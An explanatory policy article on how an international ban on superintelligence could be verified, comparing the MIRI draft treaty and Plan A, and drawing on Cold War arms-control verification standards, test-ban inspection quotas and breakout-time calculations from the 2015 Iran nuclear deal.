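# Adequate verification and breakout time for a ban on superintelligence

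## What would a superintelligence ban forbid, and what would have to be checked?

A superintelligence ban is an international agreement that forbids building superintelligence, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Lawfare in August 2026 that the leading AI companies say on their websites that they are trying to build it. People who want a ban mostly fear losing control of such a system. Many also fear the power it would give to whoever controlled it.

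A state that joins a ban gives up a possible advantage, so it will want to know that its rivals have done the same. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) defines verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether other states are complying. Goodwill is a poor substitute for verification, because some governments may see a strategic benefit in cheating, a risk that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats as substantial. How good the checking must be depends partly on breakout time, the time a cheat needs to get from the first violation to the forbidden capability. A slow inspectorate may still catch the cheat if that takes five years, but it is close to useless if it takes five weeks.

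As of October 2026, no such ban is in force. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt. The backers of a rival plan put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

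### Why inspectors would count chips

A current AI model consists mostly of its weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it behaves. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. Afterwards, anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, a process called inference. Engineers measure a training run by its total FLOP, or arithmetic operations. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

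How quickly a run reaches such a total depends on the chips it uses. The usual unit of computing capacity is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues set at 989 trillion FLOP per second. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world would have about 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. As training methods improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach the same capability. This improvement, called algorithmic progress, slowly weakens any limit set in FLOP.

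Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they concede that nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Testing it after training is too late, because the weights already exist and somebody may have copied them. The parties would then have to control inference as well as training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. A model that could do AI research might also help its owners find algorithms that need less compute, and so get around a limit on hardware.

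The drafters of a ban therefore resort to restricting the ingredients of superintelligence, namely chips, training compute and research. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) rates computing power among the most promising things to check because advanced AI cannot do without it. Chips are also practical to check because they are specialised and expensive, frontier training needs thousands of them, and only a few companies can design or manufacture them. Research is much harder to monitor. A new training method can be a few pages of text, and inspectors would have to look for it by monitoring the people able to think of it. Scher and colleagues estimate that these people number in the thousands or tens of thousands.

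Any stand-in for superintelligence will forbid some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones. A limit on training compute, for example, would catch a large medical model but miss a dangerous model trained on a small cluster with a cleverer method. Scher and colleagues deal with the harmless cases through exemptions, such as those for medical technology and self-driving vehicles. For the dangerous ones, they rely on restrictions on research and a legal presumption that unauthorised AI development beyond the agreement's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove what a forbidden training run was for.

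### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work in the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI. Their draft, which appeared in November 2025, is the most fully worked-out text of a ban among the proposals discussed here. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all states. The two would form its first Executive Council, each with a veto, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections. The central rules concern the size of training runs:

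| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free, with no report |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report beforehand; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as best guesses and chose them cautiously. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and the weights of many of them were public. Nobody can take back public weights, so they would let people keep running the old models and forbid only further training of them on a large scale.

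The rule on chips would cover even small clusters. Any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, or with more memory than 16 H100s have, would have to be in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and three eight-chip H100 servers in one building would exceed the limit. Chips in separate places would count as one cluster if they work together or if the links between them are fast enough. Each party would have 120 days to find, register and consolidate its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Smaller sets could stay where they are, as long as their owners do not combine them or rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring.

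The limit is so low because a cluster that stays under it trains slowly. At full rated speed, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴, and real training runs are slower. An owner who stays under the limit could hardly complete a forbidden run by accident, and completing one on purpose would take a long time. A declared site with 100,000 H100s, running at rated speed, would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. At large sites, inspectors must therefore know what the chips are doing as well as where they are, and above all whether they are running an old model or training a new one. Scher and colleagues expect this to require inspectors with continuing physical access at first, until engineers can build tamper-resistant mechanisms into the chips.

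The draft also restricts research. A sister text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has different institutions but gives the full wording on this point. If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* lists five kinds of restricted research:

- better methods for making frontier models;
- training methods that work across scattered sites or on consumer hardware;
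- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Officials would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. To check compliance, they might interview researchers, track where those researchers work and live, and place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they argue that these restrictions are unavoidable because better algorithms would keep raising capabilities if the parties capped only compute.

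The draft's most extreme enforcement measure is force. The coalition would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate to other ways of disrupting a project. The book's version is more explicit, and lets a party sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize chip clusters, or destroy hardware by military action if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside the treaty or outside it, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty's rules. These measures are a last resort after trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but a party may skip those steps in an emergency.

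The halt would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. One possible condition for lifting it, according to Scher and colleagues, is a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. Six people wrote it, including Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen (Axios, *First look*, 2026). *AI 2040* presents its year-by-year scenario as a recommendation rather than a forecast. In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the meantime, they want to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their successors faster and faster.

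The deal described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor who stresses that he speaks only for himself, starts with hardware. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (all but about 1.5 per cent, by the authors' estimate) and move them into licensed data centres that the other side may audit. Some of the monitoring equipment does not exist yet and would take one to two years to develop.

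Under Plan A, once the parties have declared their compute, they stop all new training while they negotiate. Plan A then differs from the MIRI draft by letting training resume under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches the best human experts, and spend the following years using those systems to work on alignment. Rodriguez and Cox note that the pause may continue indefinitely if the problem remains unsolved.

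Compute keeps growing throughout. *Plan A by AI 2040* describes a cap that limits production growth to fourfold a year, and a United States allowance of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That allowance is fifty times the global stock that the same forecasters had earlier projected for the end of 2027.

Plan A would make research open by requiring frontier companies to publish their algorithms and let outsiders examine their models. However, *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes a recommendation against releasing the weights of the most capable models, because a secret project could use them. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries observed.

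### Where the two proposals differ

The MIRI draft freezes AI capabilities near their present level, while Plan A lets them rise under audit to the threshold of superintelligence. Inspectors under the MIRI draft look for forbidden research and for any unapproved training run above a fixed number of FLOP. Plan A permits much of that activity, so its inspectors look mainly for hidden chips and research, or for training that exceeds the limit in force at the time.

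This difference reflects a disagreement about which danger is worse. Plan A calls a complete halt "Plan S" and takes it seriously, but argues that even a well-run halt could plausibly collapse within a decade or so and lead to a new race. It cites the START treaties on nuclear arms, which fell apart after about thirty years. It also says that someone who expects the deal to be stable, and who doubts that more capable AI would help much with safety, should prefer Plan S. Scher and colleagues share that doubt about more capable AI. They argue that early human-level systems may be neither aligned nor controllable, and that staking everything on such systems solving alignment would be an irresponsible gamble.

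The proposals differ most on algorithms. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected that if researchers can share their findings freely, they will probably discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and auditing large data centres would then protect nobody. An author replied that limits on sharing research would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but said he was open to harsher rules if the political will appeared. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress by getting most of its gains from added compute, but it has no counterpart to the MIRI draft's list of banned research, which is a serious gap if efficient methods are easy to find.

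### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

People often use "monitoring", "verification" and "enforcement" interchangeably, but they refer to different jobs. Suppose a satellite image shows a warehouse giving off far more heat than its declared use explains. Monitoring is collecting the image. Verification is deciding whether the warehouse holds an undeclared chip cluster, in breach of the agreement. This takes judgement, because the heat might come from an ordinary industrial process. Enforcement is what the other parties then do about a breach. A ban can fail at any of the three, and even excellent satellite images help little if governments cannot agree on what they show.

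In the MIRI draft, the United States and China monitor independently, partly through national technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection), and each can reach its own verdict. The book's version adds deadlines for disputes. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. If the council approves an inspection of a suspected site, the state must open the site within 24 hours.

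Plan A provides plenty of monitoring but very little procedure for anything else. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes a passage in which regulators disagree about a risky training method, the American president calls Xi Jinping, and the two bargain and threaten until both agree to ban it. The essay objects that the "deal" amounts to a transparency mechanism, with raw power settling everything else. One of Plan A's authors largely accepted this description in a reply. He said that beyond open research and a provision for destroying compute, states would have to muddle through case by case, which he still considered a significant improvement.

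Plan A's main safeguard against a collapse of the deal is to put each country's new data centres within easy reach of the rival's army. China would build in Canada, and the United States would build in Mongolia. Plan A argues that if the deal broke down, each owner would destroy its chips before the other side could seize them.

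## What does "adequate verification" mean in arms control?

For the nuclear treaties of the Cold War, American officials asked for "adequate" verification, and later for "effective" verification. They used both words to mean checks good enough to reveal a dangerous violation while they could still respond. Such checks were not guaranteed to catch every breach, and no inspectorate could guarantee that for the MIRI draft or Plan A either.

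### From "adequate" to "effective"

The standard took shape in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969 and in which the United States and the Soviet Union tried to cap their long-range nuclear weapons. Krass (1985) subtitled his book *Verification* "How much is enough?" His chapter *The politics of verification*, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), traces the phrase "adequately verifiable" to President Nixon's instructions to his SALT delegation. In 1977 Congress made "adequate verification" a legal requirement for arms control agreements. The House of Representatives had suggested "effective", but the Senate thought "adequate" was less ambiguous.

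Under Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty met the standard if American intelligence would detect any Soviet cheating that posed a significant military risk, or upset the strategic balance, in time for an effective response. The Carter administration had to defend this standard in 1979 when it asked the Senate to ratify SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told the senators that a Soviet cheat faced a "double bind": cheating small enough to stay hidden would change nothing militarily and hardly be worth the political risk, while cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for the United States to react. Aspin (1979), in *The Verification of the SALT II Agreement*, agreed that satellites and other national technical means were ample for detecting any attempt to gain a significant advantage.

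Two researchers at Ohio State University, Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman, quantified this argument for a mock Senate hearing. Their paper, the Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), divides a new weapon's path into research, development, testing, production and deployment. If the United States has only an even chance of noticing each of the last four stages, its chance of missing all four is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6 per cent. Since a major weapon takes at least ten years to go from research to deployment, they thought a timely warning was extremely likely. The 6 per cent figure is too optimistic, because it assumes the four chances are independent, and a state that can fool satellites at the test site can probably fool them at the factory. It also treats discovery at deployment the same as discovery during development, even though the earlier discovery would give the other side years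 more to react.

Critics on the right thought the standard was too lax. The Reagan administration replaced "adequate" with "effective", which the Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes as a more stringent test with an emphasis on on-site inspection. Reagan's first arms control director, Eugene Rostow, also wanted treaties that would create fewer ambiguous situations. Krass objected that "changing the word does not change the problem".

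Paul Nitze, a veteran arms negotiator, defined effective verification at Senate hearings in early 1988 on the INF Treaty, which abolished Soviet and American ground-based missiles of intermediate and shorter range. If the other side moved "beyond the limits of the treaty in any militarily significant way", he said, the United States would be able to "detect such violation in time to respond effectively" and so "deny the other side the benefit of the violation". This wording appears in a 1992 report of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reproduced in *Presidential Report to the Congress* by David Hafemeister (2005), a physicist who had worked on the committee's staff. CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* gives nearly the same definition of what the president meant by "effective".

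This definition is the 1970s formula, but it makes explicit that the response must cancel the cheat's gain. The bigger change was in the means of checking, because the INF Treaty gave each side inspectors on the other's territory. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition for START, the treaty that reduced long-range arsenals, and added that verification should also reveal "patterns of marginal violations that do not present immediate risk to U.S. security". This covers cheating through many small steps, each too minor to justify a response.

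### The standard as an inequality

Under Nitze's definition, verification is adequate if the other side would detect any militarily significant violation, have time to respond, and have a response that removes the violation's benefit. Violations that are not militarily significant can go undetected without making verification inadequate.

A treaty violation can go undetected and still be judged militarily insignificant, as happened under the INF Treaty. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type on the treaty's list. American monitoring had not detected these missiles or those in Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviet Union had transferred 72 of them to its allies without declaring them. The US administration nevertheless told the Senate that it would be a mistake to delay START because of them. By then the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles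 under the treaty, about 25 times as many as it had transferred. Hafemeister also reviewed six other Soviet violations on the official list, including missiles parked outside the agreed boundaries, and found none militarily significant.

For a violation that is significant, the question of time comes down to one inequality:

**breakout time > time to detect + time to confirm + time to decide + time to act**

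Both sides of the inequality are measured from the start of the violation. Detection ends when monitors pick up the first sign of it. Confirmation turns that sign into a finding. SIPRI's *Introduction* divides this step into processing the data, analysing them and identifying whether the event is a violation, usually with help from other sources. Governments then decide what to do. The time to act runs until the response takes effect, which may be long after it begins.

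The response window is the breakout time minus the time needed to confirm a violation, decide what to do and deploy a counter. Detection is useful only if it happens within this window. Suppose a forbidden missile takes five years to build, and the victim needs six months to confirm the violation, six months to decide and two years to deploy a counter. The response window is two years. If the missile takes only two years to build, even instant detection comes too late, because the response takes three. Better satellites would not solve this, because they shorten only the time to detect and perhaps the time to confirm, and deciding and deploying still take two and a half years.

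Brown relied on the same reasoning in April 1979, after the United States had lost two listening posts in Iran that it used to monitor Soviet missile tests. The New York Times reported his estimate that restoring adequate verification would take about a year. He said the Soviets would need a "period of years" to complete the kind of work that might violate the treaty, so the United States could tolerate a year of reduced monitoring.

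Confirmation can also take years. A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and the United States suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The dispute was over how to estimate explosive yield from seismic data, because the rock under the Soviet test site differed from the rock in Nevada. In 1987, according to Hafemeister, who was the State Department's technical lead on the issue, six American agencies split three to three. President Reagan broke the tie by charging the Soviets with a "likely" violation. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 suggested that the Soviets had complied, and President Bush withdrew the charge in 1990. Hafemeister believes that politics had distorted the original finding. A three-year delay does little harm when a weapons programme takes ten years, but it would defeat a ban if a violator could complete the prohibited work in one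 year.

A government can save time by acting on weaker evidence. The Mershon Center paper argues that a state need not prove a violation beyond reasonable doubt. It can raise a suspicion early and treat the other side's reply as further evidence. The MIRI draft also lowers the standard of proof, by presuming that unauthorised AI development is an attempt at superintelligence. A lower standard leads to more false accusations, and each one slightly weakens the agreement.

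The last test, whether a response exists, was comparatively easy for the superpowers to meet because each already had a large deterrent and could build more weapons if the other cheated. But the Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* argued that the United States had failed to respond effectively to Soviet violations since 1961 and had let the Soviet Union keep the gains.

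### Why the standard tightens near zero

Brown's double bind depended on the size of the arsenals. Ten hidden warheads add 0.2 per cent to a permitted arsenal of 5,000, but 20 per cent to one of 50. When the limit is high, a cheat needs a large hidden force to gain anything, and large forces are hard to hide. Nitze conceded in the INF hearings that no verification regime could rule out a few missiles somewhere in the Soviet Union. But he said a militarily significant force would be costly and risky to keep, and would become steadily less reliable without flight tests (*INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, a press report of his testimony). William Colby, a former head of the CIA, made the same distinction, saying the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988).

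When a treaty allows large arsenals, verification can be considered adequate even if it misses a lot of cheating. Krass discusses a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives. Its backers would have called it adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. Monitors could therefore miss 1 per cent a year, which then meant one tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for at least 1,000 weapons. This was small compared with existing stockpiles, but Brown doubted that any president could defend it in public, and expected such a position to reach the front page of the New York Times.

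In 1961, Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, described how two distrustful powers might disarm in stages. Inspection could be light at first, because each side would keep enough weapons to make a little cheating harmless. As the permitted number fell, the two sides could tolerate less uncertainty, so inspection would have to increase. Wiesner's curve relating inspection to disarmament stops where each side keeps a small deterrent. Krass extends it to zero weapons, where the tolerable uncertainty also approaches zero and the inspection required becomes intolerable, because a handful of hidden weapons could give their owner enormous power.

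Krass nevertheless thought the curve "almost certainly invalid" as a general rule. It implied that demands for verification should relax as arsenals grew, but arsenals had grown since 1961 and the demands had become stricter. Wiesner had also counted weapons and ignored improvements in their accuracy and reliability. Above all, he had assumed that distrust would stay constant while the parties disarmed. Critics replied that states would either come to trust each other as they disarmed or stop long before they approached zero.

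The growth of arsenals is a good objection to Wiesner's forecast of what governments will demand, but it doesn't change his arithmetic, since ten weapons still matter more against 50 than against 5,000. The objection about trust is stronger, but it depends on a long series of reductions during which the parties learn to trust each other. A superintelligence ban would permit no superintelligence from its first day, so its parties would start at the end of the curve that requires the most verification, with only the trust they already had.

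Inspection also does not reliably produce trust. Krass describes an experiment in which student supervisors each oversaw two workers, one of whom they could watch closely. Both workers produced the same amount. When the experimenters asked which one needed closer watching in future, almost all the supervisors trusted the worker they had not been watching. They seem to have reasoned that the watched worker might have worked only because somebody was looking.

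A ban on superintelligence is easier to verify than nuclear disarmament in two ways. First, a nuclear state can cheat immediately by keeping warheads it already has, but nobody has a superintelligence yet, so a cheater would have to build one, which leaves some time for detection. Second, a limit of zero on superintelligence does not make every breach significant. A hidden cluster of 17 H100s would break the MIRI draft's rules, but it would still train models very slowly. The parties would have to work out how large a hidden cluster, or how good a hidden algorithm, would make superintelligence achievable.

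### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s are a good example of governments trying to agree on how much doubt to accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground tests were hard to verify because analysts could not always tell from seismograph records whether a tremor was an earthquake or an explosion. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some unidentified tremors, and the negotiators argued for years about how many visits to allow on Soviet territory.

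| Date | Soviet offer, per year | American request, per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | None | – |
| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| February 1963 | 2 or 3 | 7 |
| April 1963 | 2 or 3, perhaps to be withdrawn | About 4 (30 over seven years) |

Most of these figures come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Those for December 1962 are from Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). The April compromise is described in a newspaper report of the time, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, which relied on unnamed sources.

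Kennedy wrote that inspections went "to the heart of a reliable agreement". Khrushchev answered that they were in general unnecessary, and that he had accepted two or three only to reach an agreement. His government had earlier dismissed inspections as a way to send in "NATO spies".

A hypothetical example illustrates the difference between three and seven inspections a year. Suppose seismographs record 70 unexplained tremors in a year, one of which is a secret test, and inspectors choose sites at random. They would have a 4 per cent chance of visiting the test site with three inspections and a 10 per cent chance with seven. If ten of the 70 tremors were secret tests, the chance of visiting at least one test site would rise to 37 per cent with three inspections and 68 per cent with seven. Real inspectors could improve their odds by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but their chance of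 detecting a test would be reduced by the possibility of visiting the right site and finding nothing.

Seven visits are thus better than three, but neither number is obviously enough. Someone who thinks a single hidden test is dangerous will find both quotas far too low, but three could be acceptable to someone who thinks that only a long series of tests matters and that a one-in-three risk of exposure would deter Moscow. Krass describes a similar choice, in which a government may insist on a 90 per cent chance of detection for its own assurance or settle for perhaps 30 per cent as enough to deter cheating. He finds no objective answer, because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and on what a successful violation would gain. Even officials within the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print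 Volume VII*.

The negotiators never agreed on a number of on-site inspections. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed a treaty 21 days later, as ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) recounts. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect with high confidence from outside the other's territory. Politics also helped. The American negotiator, Averell Harriman, concluded that Khrushchev wanted the treaty mainly for use in his quarrel with China, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

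So the governments got their treaty by leaving out the part they could not agree how to verify. A superintelligence ban has no comparable part to leave out, because if it covered only the training runs that are easy to detect, a cheat could evade it by training in secret.

### How far "significant" can stretch

Both sides can abuse a standard that rests on the word "significant". Governments that want to keep a treaty can dismiss violations as insignificant. When the Reagan administration accused Moscow of breaking the SALT agreements, Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the first of them, replied that the alleged breaches had no "substantial" military significance. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a hostile account of the SALT years, accuses the Nixon and Carter administrations of misleading Congress about Soviet compliance.

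Opponents of a treaty can stretch the word the other way, until any conceivable violation counts. Krass cites an analysis of Reagan officials who called a ban on anti-satellite weapons unverifiable, many of whom opposed such a ban in any form. He also recalls that Nixon told his negotiators to demand on-site inspection if the Soviets proposed a ban on multiple-warhead missiles. Smith thought Nixon must have known the Soviets would refuse this condition. Senator Barry Goldwater was more candid about SALT II. He decided that it was adequately verifiable but said in Aviation Week & Space Technology's *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate* that he would vote against it anyway.

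Krass borrows a division of the American debate into three schools. The "substantive" school, which includes Brown and Smith, cares only about violations that alter the military balance. The "legalistic" school objects to every violation because a state that gets away with small breaches will try larger ones. This worry is reasonable, and Baker's concern with patterns of marginal violations partly addresses it. But meeting this school's standard requires far more sensitive monitoring, which produces more false alarms. The "metaphysical" school starts from the maxim that "we have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden". The maxim is true by definition and would be equally true of a state that had hidden nothing. Its adherents want proof that no cheating has occurred, which no inspectorate can supply.

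Krass sides with the substantive school, mainly because it makes people argue about what a violation would achieve. His preference suits a superintelligence ban, but it would not make the ban lenient. If one hidden project could be decisive, even the substantive school would have to worry about it. The parties could make violations harder to excuse by agreeing beforehand what size of hidden cluster counts as significant, but they would have to keep lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

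Governments would also have to say what they were comparing the ban with. During the SALT II hearings, a senator told Defense Secretary Harold Brown that the word "adequately" bothered him, and asked how Mrs Brown would feel if her husband said he had been adequately faithful. Brown replied that it would "depend upon the alternative offered". A government may accept considerable doubt about its rivals' compliance if it expects an open race to superintelligence to end in disaster, but it will accept much less if it mostly fears losing the race.

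## How did breakout time set the inspections in Iran?

Negotiators have based an agreement's terms on a breakout time once, in the 2015 deal between Iran and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China (the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action). The American negotiators wanted Iran to need at least a year to make the material for one nuclear bomb. They used that minimum to work out how many centrifuges Iran could keep and how much enriched uranium it could store.

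### How the IAEA decides how often to inspect

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had long faced a similar problem. It has to decide how often to send inspectors to check that states are not diverting uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to bombs.

The IAEA starts with a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of missing nuclear material from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear explosive. Its 2022 glossary sets this at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235 is the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction, and highly enriched uranium contains at least 20 per cent of it.

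The agency then estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. It assumes the worst: that the state has already built the workshops, tested the process and made all the other components. Inspectors should discover a diversion in roughly the time the conversion takes. The IAEA's 2001 glossary turns this principle into timeliness goals:

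| Material | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

Inspections under these goals are too infrequent for the most dangerous materials. A state that took highly enriched uranium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish making bomb parts from it about three weeks before the next inspection.

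The agency must also decide how much to check on each visit. The 2001 glossary gives two target probabilities for detecting a diversion by checking the accounts and the material: 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low"). Suppose somebody has emptied ten of the 100 containers in a store. An inspector who opens containers at random has to open 20 for a 90 per cent chance of finding an empty one, and three for a 20 per cent chance. The agency usually keeps the probability of a false alarm at 5 per cent or less. These figures apply to material that a state has declared, and don't indicate the chance of finding a secret plant.

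The IAEA may accept slower detection in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities. It has since moved from uniform criteria towards targets for each state, based on how that state could acquire a significant quantity of nuclear material.

### How to calculate a breakout time

In the debate about Iran, breakout time usually meant the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Natural uranium contains 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Power reactors commonly use uranium enriched to about 5 per cent, while bomb designers prefer about 93 per cent. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier molecules drift outwards.

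Engineers measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU) and rate a centrifuge by the SWU it delivers in a year. The basic calculation is a division:

**breakout time = SWU needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × SWU per centrifuge per year)**

The SWU needed depend heavily on the starting material. The physicist John Holdren, in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, puts the work for one kilogram of 93 per cent uranium at 202 SWU from natural uranium, 58 SWU from 5 per cent uranium and 5.3 SWU from 60 per cent uranium. He takes 25 kg as enough for an implosion bomb, in which explosives compress the uranium. A plant with 5,060 of Iran's oldest centrifuges, each delivering 1 SWU a year, would need these times to make 25 kg:

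| Starting material | Amount needed | Work needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,800 kg | 5,050 SWU | 12 months |
| 5 per cent uranium | about 490 kg | 1,450 SWU | 3.4 months |
| 60 per cent uranium | 39 kg | about 130 SWU | 10 days |

Uranium enriched to 5 per cent is closer to 93 per cent than it looks, because most of the work of enrichment is removing uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 per cent there are 19, and at 60 per cent there are fewer than one. Holdren calculates that 71 per cent of the work is done once the uranium reaches 5 per cent, and 97 per cent once it reaches 60 per cent. A state with a stock of partly enriched uranium can therefore break out much faster without adding centrifuges.

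These are theoretical minimums. A real plant would lose time to faulty machines and to rearranging the pipework.

### The limits that bought a year

In March 2015, during the talks, the former head of IAEA safeguards, Olli Heinonen, published his own estimates in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. Iran had about 9,000 centrifuges running and another 9,000 installed but idle. He calculated that breakout with the running machines would take six to seven months from natural uranium, but only three months if Iran used its stock of 3.5 per cent enriched uranium. Switching on the idle machines would cut that to four to six weeks.

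Press reports at the time suggested that Iran would keep about 6,500 centrifuges. Heinonen estimated that this would give nine months, or seven to eight if Iran also kept 500 kg of enriched uranium gas. Both fell short of the American goal of a year. The final terms, in EEAS's *Annex I* (the text posted by the European Union's diplomatic service), were tighter:

- no more than 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type, for 10 years;
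- no enrichment above 3.67 per cent, for 15 years;
- no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level, for 15 years;
- no enrichment at Fordow, a plant inside a mountain, for 15 years.

The limit on Iran's uranium stock mattered as much as the limit on its centrifuges. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* estimated that Iran's low-enriched uranium, if enriched further, could fuel about seven warheads. The 300 kg allowed by the deal contains about 7 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, so to make one bomb Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium, the slowest row of the table. Before the deal took effect in January 2016, Iran got rid of 98 per cent of its stock and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

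The official estimate was that Iran would now need at least a year to break out. The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. For example, if the old centrifuges delivered 0.8 SWU a year instead of 1, the 12 months in the table would become 15. Jon Wolfsthal, who worked on the National Security Council under President Obama, wrote that the one-year figure was meant to leave time "to generate an international response". The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes him, along with a State Department official who called the figure helpful for "selling" the deal politically.

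### The access that went with the limits

Detecting and confirming a violation would use up part of the year. Heinonen thought the IAEA would spot a violation within about two weeks if Iran did not conceal it, and that the agency's board would need another week or two to act. If Iran did conceal it, inspectors would have to rely on environmental samples, which laboratories need at least two months to analyse. Collecting a second round of samples and hearing Iran's explanations would take at least another month, and he feared that only three or four months would then remain for a response.

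The deal shortened the first step at the declared plants. Inspectors could enter the enrichment buildings at Fordow and at the main site, Natanz, every day if they asked. Instruments measured enrichment levels continuously, so inspectors could tell whether Iran had gone above 3.67 per cent without waiting for laboratory results. Electronic seals and cameras monitored the centrifuges in storage. Iran also agreed to raise the number of approved inspectors to between 130 and 150.

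Other terms dealt with plants that Iran might build in secret. The IAEA could track all of Iran's uranium ore concentrate for 25 years, and the rotor tubes and bellows of its centrifuges for 20. To run a secret plant, Iran would have had to obtain both uranium and centrifuges outside this surveillance. These terms were to last longer than the limits on enrichment.

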